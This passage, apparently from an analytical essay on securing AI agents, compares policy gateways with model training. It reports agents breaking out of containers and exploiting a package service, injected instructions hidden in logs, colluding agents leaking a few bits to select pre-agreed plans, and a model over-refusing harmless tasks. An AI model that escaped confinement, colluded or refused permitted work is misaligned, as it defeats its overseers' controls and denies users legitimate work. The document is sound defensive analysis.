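Six open-source agents in public use had much weaker defences than these research systems. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, checked the agents, three for coding and three for the web, for ten kinds of defence. Most of the defences it found were partial, and none of the agents had information flow control, formal verification or identity management.

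The coding agents differed a good deal on least privilege. Codex had a sandbox by default, while Gemini CLI and OpenHands recommended putting the whole agent in a container but left the user to do it. OpenHands also used its own model to rate the risk of each tool call, and required the user's consent only if the rating was high. This makes the model part of the trusted computing base for deciding when consent is needed.

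Complete mediation was weaker still. All six agents recorded their actions, but none had software to check the records for suspicious patterns. The survey covers versions that have since changed, such as Codex 0.53, so it is better evidence of the agents' early designs than of their current ones.

The survey also follows five published flaws in AutoGPT, a popular autonomous agent. In one, the agent could overwrite its own container's configuration file, so an injected instruction could give an attacker control of the host at the next restart. The developers made the file read-only. In another, AutoGPT checked only the first word of a shell command, and the later versions in the survey still did.

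Kim and colleagues criticise the repairs for limiting the consequences of prompt injection without preventing it. But if nobody can reliably prevent injection, limiting its consequences is the right priority. The incomplete check on commands is the more serious failing.

### Would a well-trained model be enough?

If training could make a model reliably refuse harmful actions, organisations would not need a gateway and could avoid the gateway's wrongful refusals. The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 lend some support to this objection to gateways.

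After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of hacking evaluation. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the system prompt and surrounding software used in OpenAI's products could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold without further training. OpenAI also found that its auto-review feature, in which another model examines calls that need extra permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

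A hundredfold reduction is valuable, but it lowers the rate without bringing it to zero. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredth of that is seven. This is only a rough illustration, since the agents influenced one another. Their cooperation also makes a low rate less reassuring, because all the others can use what one agent discovers.

A model's behaviour also depends on things unrelated to whether an action is permitted, such as the length of its input. Kodathala hid an instruction to leak data inside an otherwise harmless log and tested the log at four lengths. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused when the log had about 500 tokens but attempted the leak at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000. Across the five models tested, the gateway blocked all 12 attempts because its rule does not depend on the surrounding text.

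Published success rates for model-based defences have proved unreliable. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a study in which attackers bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported rates were close to zero for most of them. Gateways reported to have stopped every attack could also fail in later tests. But unlike model-based defences, gateways have rules that an engineer can read to work out what they permit, so the evidence for them doesn't have to come only from tests.

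Like gateways, models trained to be cautious can waste users' time by refusing harmless tasks. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in the multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the benchmark with attacks, so the figure may not apply to ordinary use.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that a model has to interpret ambiguous instructions, and that its behaviour can vary between runs or with small changes to its input. A model with these properties is not a sound basis for a guarantee. The paper still supports using both kinds of defence together, with the model planning the work and an independent mechanism authorising it.

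This reply shows that outside enforcement helps, but not that it is sufficient. No rule can describe some harms, such as a tactless email or a misleading summary, and the model's training may be the only protection against them.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared blocking with punishment in a simulated town of Grok agents, who could commit crimes such as theft and arson. Rules that refused these actions before they took effect stopped 341 attempts in 18 runs, and no crime occurred. Keeping signed records without enforcing anything made no difference. Punished agents typically offended again within a simulated hour. The experiment used one model, one agent committed most of the crimes, and two of the researchers designed the protocol they were testing. Still, the results suggest that a log can't be relied on to change an agent's behaviour.

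It also showed a limit of central gateways. When one organisation ran the checks for everybody and cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents. A gateway protects the organisation that runs it, but outsiders have to trust that organisation to run the checks honestly.

### Can anything confine a capable agent?

The second objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it. The tests of the four enforcement systems don't show whether this is true. Yuan and colleagues exclude calls that bypass their interception, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that the attacker cannot bypass the tool interface. The other tests also used fixed attacks aimed at the model. No capable agent spent days attacking the gateway in any of the tests.

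Hyland-Wood and colleagues summarise a closer experiment in which a red team played the part of a model trying to insert hidden flaws into software. Measures such as monitoring by a weaker, trusted model made the red team much less likely to succeed, but did not make success impossible.

Two of the three main incidents of 2026 provide little evidence about confinement, because the agents at the UK AI Security Institute and in Anthropic's tests already had internet access. The OpenAI incident did test confinement. OpenAI's network block stopped a direct connection, but two agents independently broke out of their containers, and agents repeatedly exploited the package service.

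*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that these failures show incomplete use of the principles. That explanation fits the package service better than the container breakout, which it does not cover. The breakout involved a flaw in the isolation mechanism itself, the kind of failure we would expect if the objection is right. The relevant principle is economy of mechanism, and the paper concedes that containment is hard to validate when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

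*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* argues that even if a gateway reduces a leak to almost nothing, capable agents can use what remains to send the most damaging facts. One bit is enough to reveal whether a company is about to be sold, and ten bits can select one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans that the agents agreed on in advance. Limiting how much information gets out therefore doesn't limit the harm. This argument concerns the worst case, but it gives organisations a reason to also restrict what the recipient of a message can do.

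### Could the reply be proved wrong?

When an agent escapes, anyone can reply that the principles were not fully applied. As it stands, that reply is almost impossible to refute, because any escape means that some access went unchecked or some trusted component failed.

The reply becomes testable if someone commits to a boundary beforehand. Independent reviewers would list every channel and trusted component, publish their judgement that the design meets the principles, and then let capable agents attack it with plenty of time. Several results would count against the reply:

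- An agent gets through a component that the reviewers had judged correct. This would suggest that people cannot verify such components well enough.
- An agent gets out by a path missing from the list. This would suggest that people cannot make the list complete, so complete mediation is out of reach in practice.
- The boundary holds, but only because the agent can no longer do useful work.

OpenAI's rebuilt research environment could provide part of such a test. OpenAI has stated its new network limits in advance, and it is developing tools that regularly attack the environment using its own models. An escape from this environment would support the objection much more strongly than the July incident does. A long period without an escape would support the reply only if outsiders could also learn how hard the agents had tried to get out.

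The evidence so far suggests that competent organisations won't always apply the principles completely, even when they know about them. OpenAI had explicit warnings about the package service and still left it in place after the first repair. The survey found no agent with all ten kinds of defence. Operators should therefore expect any single barrier to have a flaw.

### More layers or a simpler mechanism?

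Drawing on its incident, OpenAI now advises organisations never to assume that one control is fully robust, and to protect each security objective with several overlapping, independent controls. These should cover prevention, detection and limiting the damage, so that an agent has to defeat all of them at once. OpenAI adds that checking these controls once is not enough, because several unrelated changes over a few weeks can together open a gap.

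Keeping safeguards independent of one another is the difficult part. At OpenAI, a single intrusion put both prevention and detection at risk because it exposed the monitoring sensors' credentials. The package service was also a protective layer, meant partly to keep containers from contacting public registries directly.

Adding layers can conflict with economy of mechanism, because each layer adds code to inspect and ways for components to interfere with one another. In the survey's example, a filter removes safety instructions that a later guardrail depends on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers developed separate attacks against a model and its guard, then combined them to defeat both.

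More layers also mean more lost work. Suppose each layer wrongly refuses 1.2% of harmless calls, as AEGIS did, and a task needs 50 calls. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal is

1 − 0.988⁵⁰ ≈ 45% with one layer

1 − 0.988¹⁵⁰ ≈ 84% with three layers

Real errors would overlap, which would lower the second figure.

A useful test of a proposed layer is what an agent could do after taking it over. If the layer can only refuse requests and holds no credentials, the agent can do roughly what it could have done without the layer. But an agent that takes over a layer with keys or its own internet connection, as the package service had, gains that access. Several small filters can therefore be compatible with economy of mechanism, since engineers can inspect each one separately, while a privileged service needs a much stronger justification.
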